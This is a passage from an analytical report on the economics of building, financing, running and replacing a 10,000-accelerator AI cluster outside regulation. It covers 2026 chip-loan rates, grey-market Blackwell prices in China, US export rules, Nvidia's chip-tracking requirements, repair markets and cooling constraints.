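Fitzgerald found that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft rose 84 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. If chip purchases grew at that rate for several years, replacements would be about 16 percent of purchases with a three-year life and less than 3 percent with a six-year life. The rest would be for growth. If growth stopped for long enough, all purchases would be replacements, and a three-year life would cost twice as much a year as a six-year life.

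The hyperscalers' fleets are young. According to edgar.tools' *Meta Platforms, Inc. PP&E Disclosure*, Meta's servers and network assets rose from $68.4 billion at cost to $98.0 billion during 2025, so at least 30 percent of them by value were less than a year old. At Microsoft, whose figure also includes software, the share was at least 38 percent in June 2026. Most of the accelerators bought since 2023 won't reach the end of a six-year schedule until 2029 or later, so the largest test of those schedules is still to come.

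Depreciation charges are already rising quickly. Microsoft's total depreciation rose from $15.2 billion in fiscal 2024 to $22.0 billion in fiscal 2025 and $34.3 billion in fiscal 2026. Depreciation and amortization at Amazon's cloud business rose 66 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while its sales rose 28 percent. These increases mostly reflect how much the companies have bought, and would have happened under any plausible depreciation schedule.

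### What accounting lives mean for a buyer outside regulation

Accounting lives affect reported profit but not the cash cost of a chip. In July 2026, for example, Microsoft extended the accounting life of its buildings from 15 years to 25. The change moved more of its future data-center leases into a category that it doesn't count as capital spending. Microsoft lowered its forecast for 2026 capital spending to about $175 billion but did not otherwise change its investment plans.

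Depreciating the 10,000-chip example cluster over three years gives a charge of $133 million a year, while depreciating it over six gives $67 million. The owner pays $400 million at the start either way, and the schedule does not determine when the owner will need another $400 million. An operator with no outside shareholders may not keep such accounts.

A hyperscaler's accounting life is still some evidence of how long hardware stays useful, because it is an audited forecast by a company with years of experience. But that company can buy better chips, has customers who want them and often has limited electrical power, so an operator without a supplier would probably keep the same chips longer. If hyperscalers set their five- and six-year schedules honestly, the schedules are more likely to understate than overstate how long such an operator would use its hardware.

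Depreciation can also greatly exceed the spending needed to keep a cluster working. At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, replacement cards for the example cluster would cost at most $3.3 million a year, about a twentieth of the six-year depreciation charge.

If the owner of such a cluster decided to refresh it, the spending would also be uneven. A hyperscaler buys chips every quarter, so it can replace old ones in batches and pay for the new ones from current revenue. When a cluster is bought all at once, its chips all age together, so its owner might spend almost nothing on new accelerators for years and then need the whole $400 million, along with a seller willing to supply 10,000 chips.

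## The yearly cost of keeping a cluster going

A $400 million purchase every few years is hard to compare with regular costs such as power and payroll, so economists convert it into a capital charge. This is the equal yearly payment that would repay the price with interest while the hardware is in use. The charge depends on how long the owner uses the chips and on the return that lenders or owners want. Several large chip financings that CoreWeave and SpaceX arranged in 2026 give market figures for both.

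### The capital charge

Suppose a lender advances the hardware cost K, and the owner repays an amount A at the end of each year for n years. At a cost of capital of r, the present value of these payments has to equal what the lender advanced:

K = A / (1 + r) + A / (1 + r)² + … + A / (1 + r)^n = A × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Solving for A gives the capital charge:

A = K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

At a rate of 7.6 percent over five years, the example cluster's $400 million of accelerators cost about $99 million a year. Of this, $80 million is the purchase price spread evenly over the five years, and $19 million is the average yearly cost of capital. An owner who pays from savings also bears the cost of capital, because the money could have earned a return elsewhere.

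| Years of use | No interest | 7.6% | 16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $133 million | $154 million | $178 million |
| 5 | $80 million | $99 million | $122 million |
| 7 | $57 million | $76 million | $99 million |
| 10 | $40 million | $59 million | $83 million |

Within this range, the years of use matter more than the interest rate. At 7.6 percent, replacing the chips after three years instead of five adds $55 million a year. Raising the rate to 16 percent and still replacing the chips after five years adds $23 million a year. An owner who borrows at 16 percent and keeps the chips for seven years pays the same each year as one who borrows at 7.6 percent and keeps them for five.

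### What chip loans cost in 2026

In early December 2026 CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion for six years to buy Nvidia GPUs for its contract with Meta. Banks had offered investors a yield of at least 7.6 percent, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%*, 2026). Orders passed $10 billion, and CoreWeave cut the margin by a quarter of a point, to 3 points above the benchmark interest rate (金融界, *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价*, 2026). The final yield was therefore probably closer to 7.4 percent.

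That same week, CoreWeave's unsecured bonds due in 2032, which give holders no claim on particular chips or contracts, yielded about 16 percent. That yield is what an investor earns by buying the bonds at their fallen price, not the interest rate CoreWeave pays on them. But a new unsecured loan would have cost the company a similar rate. *CoreWeave, the Sum of the Deals* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that its chief executive told investors in November that it would not use the unsecured debt market "at current yields".

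The table lists these two financings with others. Most of the rates are effective rates from *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compared company filings.

| Financing | Yearly rate | Repayment | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, March 2026, $8.5 billion | 7% | by March 2032 | chips and Meta's contract |
| CoreWeave, December 2026, $4.35 billion | about 7.4% to 7.6% | six years | chips and Meta's contract |
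| SpaceX lease, December 2026, up to $51.3 billion | 8.28% | 4.75 years for each batch | SpaceX's own credit |
| CoreWeave, May 2026, $3.1 billion | 9% | by May 2031 | two customer contracts and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| CoreWeave, August 2026, $2.6 billion | 11% | by July 2031 | contracts averaging three years and CoreWeave's guarantee |
| CoreWeave, July 2023 | 15% | – | CoreWeave's guarantee |
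| CoreWeave bonds due 2032 | about 16% (market yield) | 2032 | CoreWeave's general promise to pay |

These rates can change quickly. In March, CoreWeave paid 2.25 points above the benchmark on the floating part of its first large Meta-backed loan, three quarters of a point less than in December. Junk bonds (bonds that rating agencies consider risky) for a data center that CoreWeave would use sold at 7 percent in June 2026, compared with 10 percent the previous November (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*).

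Most of the loans last between four and a half and six years. Every lender in the table allowed more than three years for repayment, which they might not have done if accelerators were usually worthless by then. The August loan is the best test of lenders' confidence in the hardware, because the customer contracts behind it end before the loan does. CoreWeave (2026) presented this as proof that lenders trust the long-term value of GPUs.

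The lenders behind CoreWeave's $2.6 billion loan advanced only 70 percent of the GPUs' cost, and CoreWeave has to repay them every month. If the instalments are equal and the contracts began when the loan closed, CoreWeave will still owe about 30 percent of the original GPU cost when the average contract ends. The lenders were therefore relying on three-year-old chips to earn the remaining 30 percent, with CoreWeave's guarantee if they didn't. They also wanted a high interest rate for taking that risk. Banks first marketed the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026), and CoreWeave ended up paying 5.5 points above it.

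On the August terms, the owner of the example cluster could borrow $280 million and would have to put in the other $120 million itself. If it wanted a 16 percent return on its own money, its average cost of capital would be 12.5 percent, and the capital charge would be $112 million a year for five years.

SpaceX's lease is close to a purchase by instalments. A company managed by the investment firm Apollo buys the chips, and SpaceX pays for them over about five years, after which it can take ownership for a nominal sum. *SpaceX enters $40 billion deal with Apollo for AI chip financing* (Reuters, 2026) reported in October that the planned terms included no advance payment. The signed version requires SpaceX to pay 15 percent of each batch's cost before the chips are bought, according to *SpaceX signs to rent up to $51.3 billion of GPUs* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). SpaceX then repays a nineteenth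 of the remaining cost each quarter, plus interest.

For the example cluster, this would mean $60 million in advance and about $98 million over the first year, of which $26 million is interest. The payments would shrink as the debt is paid down. In total, the owner would pay around $470 million for $400 million of hardware, and would have to find power, buildings and staff separately.

### Why the customer matters more than the chips

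CoreWeave pays less than half the interest rate on the Meta-backed loan that investors want on its unsecured bonds, although it runs the chips in both cases. The loan's rate is lower mostly because the cash to repay it will come from Meta, which has a credit rating of AA-, near the top of the scale, while all three large agencies rate CoreWeave as junk.

GPUs alone are poor collateral for a loan. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) examined credit agreements at CoreWeave and two similar companies and found that the agreements bar the borrower from selling its GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. The amount a company can borrow depends on its contracted revenue. Once a rack has power, cooling and network connections, it normally earns more by running than it would fetch in pieces, so lenders care more about the next customer than the resale price.

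Even a strong customer's payments are conditional. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) noted in *CoreWeave* that the customers' duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering working capacity. Lenders therefore need a customer they trust, an operator they can inspect, and courts that will enforce both parties' promises.

An operator outside regulation would probably lack most of this. Meta or a large bank is unlikely to sign a public five-year contract with a hidden or sanctioned site. A lender would struggle to repossess chips from a ship whose flag state ignores foreign courts, and could not repossess chips in orbit. Registering a claim on a hidden site's hardware could also reveal that the site exists.

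Two lawful companies with weak customer backing give some idea of the cost of borrowing, though neither is hiding its operations. Fermi, which is developing a power and data-center campus, pays 12.3 to 16.9 percent on loans against turbines and other power equipment. Its only document from a tenant is a non-binding letter of intent. In Indonesia, banks underwrote a $3.1 billion loan for ZanKore in September 2026 but missed their October target for selling it on to other lenders. Nvidia had offered to support the project with a contract for unsold capacity, but the contract's terms were not yet final.

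The 16 percent in the capital-charge table is thus closer to a minimum than to a typical rate for a private operator outside regulation. Many such operators probably could not borrow at any rate and would have to pay for everything in advance. A permissive state is better placed because it may have functioning courts, customers who buy openly and its own ability to borrow. SpaceX's lease is the nearest lawful parallel to state borrowing, because the lessor relies on SpaceX's overall finances rather than on one customer's contract.

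### Power, buildings and staff

The rest of the yearly bill is smaller. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a GB200 rack costs $190,000 a year to run, including $105,000 for electricity, $25,000 for maintenance and $20,000 for the network. At that rate, the example cluster's 139 racks would cost about $26 million a year.

This estimate leaves out staff, who would add $10 million a year, assuming 50 people at $200,000 each. The land, building, power and cooling systems cost a little over $200 million. Spread over 20 years, roughly the life of the cooling system at Jean Zay, that cost adds $21 million a year at 7.6 percent or $35 million at 16 percent.

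| Yearly cost | 7.6%, chips last 5 years | 16%, chips last 5 years | 16%, chips last 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | $99 million | $122 million | $178 million |
| Land, building, power and cooling systems | $21 million | $35 million | $35 million |
| Electricity | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| Maintenance, network and other | $12 million | $12 million | $12 million |
| Staff | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
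| Total | $157 million | $194 million | $250 million |

Accelerators make up 63 percent of the total in the cheapest case and 71 percent in the most expensive. Some of the other items would cost more at a remote or hidden site. Tripling the electricity price, as might happen on a ship running on diesel, would add $30 million a year, more than borrowing for the chips at 16 percent instead of 7.6 percent would.

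All three totals are based on the owner spending another $400 million to replace the accelerators after three or five years. That is a rather odd choice, because the same money would buy much more computation the second time.

### Freezing, replacing or growing

An owner that freezes the cluster, never buying newer accelerators, pays about $37 million a year for power, maintenance, staff and other running costs. Spare cards add up to $3 million a year, assuming cards fail at the rate of Delta's H100s. The total is up to about $40 million a year, or about 7 percent of the $610 million first build. Any loan payments are extra until the debt is repaid. Apart from those payments, the capital charge no longer matters to this owner, because the purchase money is already spent.

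Another owner might want the same computation indefinitely and replace the chips every five years to stay ahead of wear and lost software support. If price-performance improves by 30 percent a year, the replacement costs this fraction of the original purchase:

1 / 1.3⁵ = 0.27

The bill after five years is therefore about $108 million, and the yearly capital charge at 7.6 percent drops from $99 million to $27 million. The new chips also need less electricity for the same work. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 40 percent a year, the power bill falls from $15 million to about $3 million, and the saving of about $12 million covers nearly half of the new capital charge.

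Later replacements would cost even less. If the owner could invest money at the same 7.6 percent, it could set aside a single sum at the start to pay for every future replacement:

K × q / (1 − q), where q = 1 / ((1 + g)(1 + r))^n

Here g is the yearly improvement in price-performance. If g is 30 percent and the chips are replaced every five years, the sum is about $92 million, less than a quarter of what the first set of chips cost. Improvement of 30 percent a year may not continue forever, but most of the $92 million is spent on the first replacement, so the distant future has little effect on the sum.

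If the owner also wants its computation to grow by a fraction h each year, q becomes ((1 + h) / ((1 + g)(1 + r)))^n. Once h passes about 40 percent a year, each replacement costs more than the one before it, even after allowing for investment returns, so no finite sum can pay for all of them. The computation used to train frontier language models has been growing by 400 percent a year.

The table compares the bills at the first five-year refresh, using the 30 percent improvement and a 7.6 percent cost of capital. Doubling every year is a more modest goal than keeping pace with the frontier.

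| Policy | Computation after 5 years | Accelerator bill in year 5 | Yearly capital charge after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, with spares | same | none | none |
| Replace with equal computation | same | $108 million | $27 million |
| Double every year | 32 times as much | $3.4 billion | $850 million |
| Grow fivefold every year | 3,125 times as much | $337 billion | $83 billion |

The last row is not a forecast, because a fivefold yearly increase could hardly last another five years at the current scale of spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned about $730 billion of capital spending for 2026. An owner who started with 10,000 accelerators would already be behind the frontier, and even the spending in the last row would only keep it the same distance behind. These details barely affect the ratio between the rows. The doubling policy costs 32 times as much as equal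 replacement, and almost all of that money pays for growth rather than for replacing ageing chips.

### Whether 2026 prices break the result

The 30 percent assumption is lower than the 49 percent a year that Epoch AI measured between 2023 and 2025, but close to the gain from the H100 to the GB300, which works out to about 33 percent a year. Hardware prices in 2026 are harder to check, because large buyers negotiate them privately and Epoch AI's series stops at the end of 2025.

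Chip prices may have risen, judging by rental rates. Ornn's B200 rate rose 40 percent in the three months to early December 2026, and Nvidia was planning price changes in response to higher costs. The next table shows what equal replacement would cost after five years if chip prices rose by the same 40 percent, or if the buyer paid double, as it might have to on the grey market.

| Yearly improvement | No price rise | Prices 40% higher | Prices doubled |
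|---|---|---|---|
| 49%, the average for 2023 to 2025 | $54 million | $76 million | $109 million |
| 30% | $108 million | $151 million | $215 million |
| 6%, the rate until mid-2024 | $299 million | $418 million | $598 million |

If prices rise 40 percent, the replacement still costs well under the original $400 million unless progress also slows to 6 percent a year. Both could happen together, for example if chip factories remained short of capacity for years, but the owner would then have little reason to replace its chips.

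The 40 percent column is probably too pessimistic for a lawful buyer, because long-term rents, which matter more for a chip's price, were already falling in late November.

### Payback within a few quarters

Carpinelli and colleagues argue that a new data center can earn back its cost so quickly that it hardly matters if the chips are obsolete a few years later. In October 2025, cloud companies advertised GB200 racks for rent at $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would earn back its $4.5 million cost, including its share of the site, in about five to eight months. To allow for idle time, discounts and other costs they could not measure, the economists put the payback time at about one year.

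The reply's arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the rent. At the lowest advertised rate, a GPU rented around the clock earns about $10.50 an hour, but few owners collect that much. The table recalculates payback for the whole example cluster, with its $610 million first build and $37 million in yearly running costs. It uses B200 rents as a rough stand-in for GB200 rents and leaves out interest.

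| Rent | Hours rented | Time to earn back $610 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10.50, lowest advertised rate in October 2025 | 100% | 8 months |
| $8.92, Ornn's rate in early December 2026 | 70% | 14 months |
| $3.65, estimated five-year contract in September 2026 | 100% | 26 months |
| $2.55, the same contract after a 30 percent fall | 100% | 39 months |

An owner who rents out GPUs by the hour recovers the investment in little more than a year if the shortage lasts. An owner with a long contract takes two to three years, which leaves time to earn a profit if the chips last five years but almost none if they last only three.

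CoreWeave's results show that a company can lose money even if a single rack pays for itself quickly. In the third quarter of 2026, it lost $709 million on revenue of $3.66 billion, after $846 million of net interest, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Net interest equaled 23% of revenue. This doesn't refute Carpinelli and colleagues, because a company growing this fast pays interest on equipment that isn't earning revenue yet. They also argue that frequent replacement keeps absorbing cash even when each investment is profitable, and they consider this concern better founded than the one about payback.

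The revenue in these examples also comes from customers who can sign contracts and pay through banks. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, though either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. Four days of those payments would cover the example cluster's $157 million yearly cost. Some customers pay in advance. *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that CoreWeave collected $2.1 billion in customer advances in the third quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and that it expected another $9 billion over the following three months.

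A concealed operator cannot advertise, and its customers would have to send sensitive data to a company they could not sue. It might find a few buyers who value secrecy, but it would struggle to find enough to keep 10,000 accelerators in use. If it sold nothing, it would never recover the cost of its hardware, however high the market rent.

### Earning the refresh or simply paying for it

An operator whose only income comes from its cluster must earn enough to cover the full yearly cost, not just the running costs. If it rents out its chips for 70 percent of the year, it needs about $2.60 per GPU-hour to cover a yearly total of $157 million, $3.20 for $194 million and $4.10 for $250 million. Lawful operators could get such rents for new chips in late 2026. A private group at a hidden site has the higher costs of capital and the fewest customers, so it is the most likely to run short of money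 before its first refresh. It could still afford to keep a frozen cluster running, which takes $40 million a year, or about 65 cents per GPU-hour.

A state or a very rich owner doesn't need the cluster to earn anything. It may want a model for its own intelligence service, army or research, regardless of the market rent. It may also pay no interest. In that case, the yearly cost in the first column of the cost table falls from $157 million to about $127 million, including a full $400 million refresh every five years. The money could be spent on other things, but no lender will seize the chips if the owner makes a poor choice.

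Such an owner could also settle the whole bill at the start. Building the example cluster, running it for ten years and replacing its chips once with equal computation would cost about $1.12 billion in cash, even if the money set aside earned nothing:

$610 million + 10 × $40 million + $108 million = $1.118 billion

The refresh is a tenth of this. A backer that paid once and then lost interest, or lost access to its foreign bank accounts, could leave enough behind to keep the cluster at its original capability for a decade. At twice the normal chip price, the refresh would add another $108 million to the total, or about 10 percent.

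No comparable fund could keep a cluster near the frontier. Even the doubling policy would require $3.4 billion for accelerators in its fifth year, plus a larger building and many times the power. CoreWeave, which has paying customers and access to public debt markets, planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. A handful of governments could match that for a while, but they would also need someone willing to sell them the chips. For a sanctioned state, finding a seller would probably be harder than finding the money.

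## Buying replacements without lawful supply

A cluster's owner can find electricity, buildings and staff in almost any country, but only a handful of companies sell new accelerators. Nvidia is by far the largest, and AMD, Google and Huawei are the main alternatives. The American companies mostly rely on one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, so an owner who designed a chip instead of buying one would probably need TSMC too. Every refresh requires another purchase from one of these companies or from somebody who has already bought from them.

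Buying replacement chips can be harder than buying the original ones. By then the site has drawn power, employed people and perhaps served customers for several years, so a regulator or journalist may have found it. A chipmaker that learns where its chips ended up can refuse the next order. The law may also have changed. For example, a Malaysian company that bought Nvidia's newest chips in October 2026 without a US license would have needed one to buy more in December.

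Export rules sometimes loosen. In January 2026, the United States published terms under which exporters could sell certain accelerators to China (Federal Register, 2026). A maker could ship no more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it shipped to customers in the United States, and the buyer had to screen remote users. A Taiwanese news site reported that President Trump has said sales of Blackwell chips might follow in two to three years, once newer hardware is out (方, 2026, *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*). An owner who can wait may get easier terms, though for chips that are no longer the newest.

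### What China's grey market charges

US rules bar Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips in China, but a grey market supplies some, usually in servers with eight B300s. *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, gives a US factory price of about $550,000 per server and tracks price quotes in Shenzhen from April to October 2026. *对华禁售有钱也能买到* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 快科技, gives a figure for June.

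The November figures come from two Tom's Hardware articles. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported $2.8 million early in the month, and *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reported up to $3.4 million near its end. The December figure comes from the South China Morning Post, as summarized by 方.

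| Date in 2026 | Quoted price per server | Multiple of $550,000 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | $0.8 million to $1.0 million | 1.5 to 1.9 | 财经杂志 |
| June | over $1.1 million | 2.0 | 快科技 |
| September | over $2.2 million | 4.1 | 财经杂志 |
| October 10 | over $2.5 million | 4.6 | 财经杂志 |
| Early November | $2.8 million | 5.1 | Downing |
| Late November | up to $3.4 million | 6.2 | Ferreira |
| Early December | $3.0 million | 5.5 | 方 |

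The table converts the magazine's yuan prices at 6.7 to the dollar, the rate the magazine used. The lawful US price is less certain than a single figure implies. In June, 快科技 put it at about $400,000, which would make the June quote 2.75 times the US price. Ferreira's estimate for late November, five to six times the US price, is fairly consistent with a US price of $550,000.

At $3 million, eight grey-market chips cost as much as the 72-GPU rack that Carpinelli and colleagues priced for lawful buyers.

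These are asking prices. It is unclear how many servers sell at them, and some quotes may have been for servers that didn't exist. The magazine followed a broker who spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen and completed no sale. He waited outside a hotel where he had heard a server owner was staying, and met 40 or 50 other brokers but no owner. One seller who did seem to have a server would sell it only if the buyer also ordered eight more for later delivery. A supposed customer sent the broker forged bank records.

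The number of servers available may limit buyers more than the price does. Filling the example cluster with B300s would take 1,250 of these servers, and one of the rumors that drew the broker to Shenzhen was that 1,000 were in stock.

Reports conflict on whether B300s are available. On November 26, Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, described thousands of B300s reportedly going up for sale after a new US rule. A week later, according to 方, Shenzhen resellers said that B300s had run out and that buyers had to take H200s, H100s or even A100s. Both accounts could be right if the extra stock sold quickly. Stan also mentions a Shenzhen vendor who said he sells to Russians and Iranians. This is one trader's claim, but it suggests that buyers in sanctioned states can sometimes find a seller.

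The new rule also caused rents in China and the US to diverge. B300 rents in China rose almost 10 percent from mid-November, while the US rate fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. A buyer without lawful supply may therefore not benefit from a surplus elsewhere.

China is an imperfect proxy for other places without lawful supply. It is a very large state with its own accelerator industry, and companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have started moving their 2027 hardware budgets to domestic chips. A private group on a ship can't give up on Nvidia like that. Chinese demand is also probably why the markup is so high. A small group in a country where fewer buyers compete might pay less, or might find no traders at all.

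### The markup as a yearly cost

The capital charge is the equal yearly payment that repays the hardware's price with interest, so it rises in proportion to that price. The table shows the charge for 10,000 B300s.

| Price per server | Total price | 7.6%, used 5 years | 16%, used 5 years | 16%, used 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $550,000, lawful | $688 million | $170 million | $210 million | $142 million |
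| $2.8 million | $3.5 billion | $867 million | $1.07 billion | $724 million |
| $3.0 million | $3.75 billion | $929 million | $1.15 billion | $776 million |

A lawful company that borrows at 7.6 percent would pay $170 million a year over five years. A grey-market buyer with a 16 percent cost of capital would pay $1.15 billion a year at December's price, nearly seven times as much. Most of the gap comes from the markup, since the higher rate alone would raise the annual payment by less than a quarter.

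Even if the grey-market buyer kept every chip busy around the clock, the charge would come to about $13 per chip-hour, before electricity. An American customer could rent a B300 for far less, at $7.19 an hour. Buying at the grey-market price makes sense only for someone who can't rent at that rate or who wants to keep the work secret.

Replacing the example cluster's chips after five years with chips that provide the same total computation costs $108 million at lawful prices but about $590 million at December's markup. At the marked-up price, the owner would pay nearly 50% more than the original chips' $400 million cost, with no gain in computation.

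In general, if the owner bought the first chips lawfully and pays m times the lawful price for their replacements n years later, the second bill is this fraction of the first:

m / (1 + g)^n

If price-performance improves by g = 30 percent a year and the chips are replaced after five years, the second purchase costs more than the first once the markup multiple m exceeds 3.7. Grey-market quotes had exceeded that multiple by September 2026. At m = 5.5, the owner would have to keep the old chips for about six and a half years before replacements with equal performance cost less than the original purchase. But if the owner paid the same markup the first time, the markup would cancel out and the second purchase would cost 27 percent as much as the first.

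The markup therefore supports the claim that a cluster is harder to sustain than to build, but only for an owner who loses lawful supply after the first purchase. That owner would spend about $1.6 billion, rather than $1.12 billion, to build the example cluster, run it for ten years and replace its chips once, which a determined state could still afford.

### The November 2026 export rule

The US Commerce Department's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on November 19, 2026. It closes off several ways of getting Nvidia's best chips or renting time on them. Exporters now need a license to send advanced accelerators to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Companies based in the United States, and their subsidiaries,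 are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment.

The rule also covers remote access. The bureau said in 2009 and again in 2014 that the export regulations did not apply to renting out computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that nobody could lawfully ship to it. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center supplying a large amount of computing to companies from China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. A subsidiary counts as coming from its ultimate parent's country.

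Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If the example cluster used H100s, it would be about 13 times the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count together toward the threshold.

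A data center may also need a license years after it bought its chips. If it starts supplying large amounts of computing to the restricted companies, its owner or operator must apply for one, even if they had no part in the original export. Centers that were already doing so before the rule have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chip exports. This threat works because the centers expect to need more chips, and it would have little effect on an owner who never planned to replace them.

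The bureau warns governments that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower standing in the export-control system. This warning may be the most relevant passage for a permissive state. If the state openly hosts an unregulated cluster, its banks, universities and telephone companies could also have trouble buying chips.

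The rule also makes it harder to avoid Nvidia by designing other chips. Factories that make advanced chips must presume that certain designs are restricted data-center chips, and chip designers in countries under license requirements now have fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

Parts of the rule may change, as the bureau is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster thinks the bureau's account of the legal status of earlier data-center deals could be challenged. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the government never enforced. Outside the five named countries, the new controls are narrower than that system.

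### Nvidia's own conditions

A seller can refuse an order that the law allows. In early November, before the government published its rule, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud companies that at least 51 percent of their revenue must come from outside China. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes one person who expected the requirement to "definitely hurt business".

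Nvidia also faced political pressure. One senator wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website that it was unclear whether reports and indictments over diverted chips had led Nvidia's board to re-examine how the company checks its customers.

On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies, like CoreWeave, that mainly rent out accelerators. Fleet Intelligence is software that lets a customer prove the identity and location of its chips in a US government audit. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, the software is free, tracks the health of the chips, and checks cryptographically that nobody has tampered with them. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

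So far, the tool covers just over 100,000 data-center GPUs, about 3 percent of what Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone by the figure in *DumpsterCluster*. Nvidia's announcement names only neoclouds, so a state that runs chips for its own use may fall outside the requirement. In Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025), Nvidia said its chips had no kill switch and shouldn't have one. If that is still true, Nvidia can't use the tool to switch off a missing chip. How far such controls spread depends on how quickly owners replace older chips.

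Fleet Intelligence matters most when a company orders more chips. A cloud company that can't account for the chips it already has will probably struggle to buy more, as will anyone it has been supplying. The tool also burdens honest buyers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a US server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". He was still willing to promise to use the tool if it helped them get approval.

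### Support, software and repair

A lawful buyer can usually return a faulty card under warranty and ask the maker for help. 快科技 reports that Nvidia has said it provides no service or technical support for B300 systems diverted to a restricted destination. Owners of those systems have to find parts and technicians elsewhere or go without repairs.

Few cards would need replacing at first. At the failure rate of Delta's H100s, the example cluster would lose about 82 cards in its first year. Covering five years would take 410 spare cards, which would cost about $16 million at lawful prices and $89 million at December's markup on B300s, although older cards may carry a smaller markup.

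China has a repair trade for GPUs that can't be lawfully replaced. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies there were repairing Nvidia accelerators covered by US export bans, mostly A100s and H100s. One in Shenzhen handled up to 500 a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. Another repaired up to 200 a month and charged about a tenth of a GPU's original price. Nvidia told Reuters that only it and its approved partners could give customers the support they need.

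The repair volumes suggest otherwise, at least for common faults. At Delta's failure rate, 500 repairs a month would be enough for more than 70 clusters of 10,000 chips. Reuters did not establish how long the repaired cards last. A workshop also can't make new processors or memory stacks, so it needs broken cards to strip for parts. China has a supply of them because so many of the chips are already there. An owner with the only 10,000 H100s in a country would have to train its own repairers and take parts from its own dead cards.

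Software ages more slowly and predictably. Programs use Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, the company's programming platform. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped support for the V100 and older designs in CUDA 13, eight years after the V100 came out. If later designs also get eight years, support would end in 2028 for the A100 and in 2030 for the H100.

As with Nvidia's enterprise software, an owner can keep using an older version of CUDA for the models it already runs. If a new model needs a newer version, engineers have to adapt the model or write the missing parts themselves. A national laboratory could probably do this, but a small group might not be able to. A lack of security fixes matters less on a cluster with no outside users or internet connection.

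### New racks in old buildings

The $400 million estimate for a full refresh depends on new chips being able to use the existing power and cooling, which is becoming less likely. Nvidia rates its eight-chip A100 server at up to 6.5 kilowatts, the H100 version at 10.2 and the B300 version at about 14. Fans can cool all three. A GB200 rack with 72 chips draws around 120 kilowatts and needs liquid piped to the chips to cool them.

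Suppose the example cluster consists of H100s in a hall where each rack can take 22 kilowatts. Two H100 servers fit in a rack, so the hall has 625 racks. Only one B300 server fits in the same rack, which halves the number of chips to 5,000. Since a B300 is a little over twice as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, the hall would have slightly more computing power than before and draw less electricity. An old building can therefore often hold a replacement cluster with the same computing power, but an owner who wants ten times as much needs a different building.

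This option may not last. Nvidia presented its eight-chip server for Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, as liquid-cooled. An air-cooled site that loses access to Blackwell might have to install pipes, pumps and heat exchangers before it could use anything newer.

Carpinelli and colleagues' figures for cooling and electrical systems add up to about $900,000 per rack. If none of the old cooling and electrical equipment were usable, new systems would add $125 million to a full refresh with 139 new racks, bringing the total to $525 million. At their prices, equal replacement after five years would need about 36 racks, and new cooling and power would raise the bill from $108 million to $140 million. These are US prices for new buildings, and work in an old hall or on a ship could cost more. The installation would also bring outside contractors into a site that its owner may want to keep hidden.

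### Exposure over several purchases

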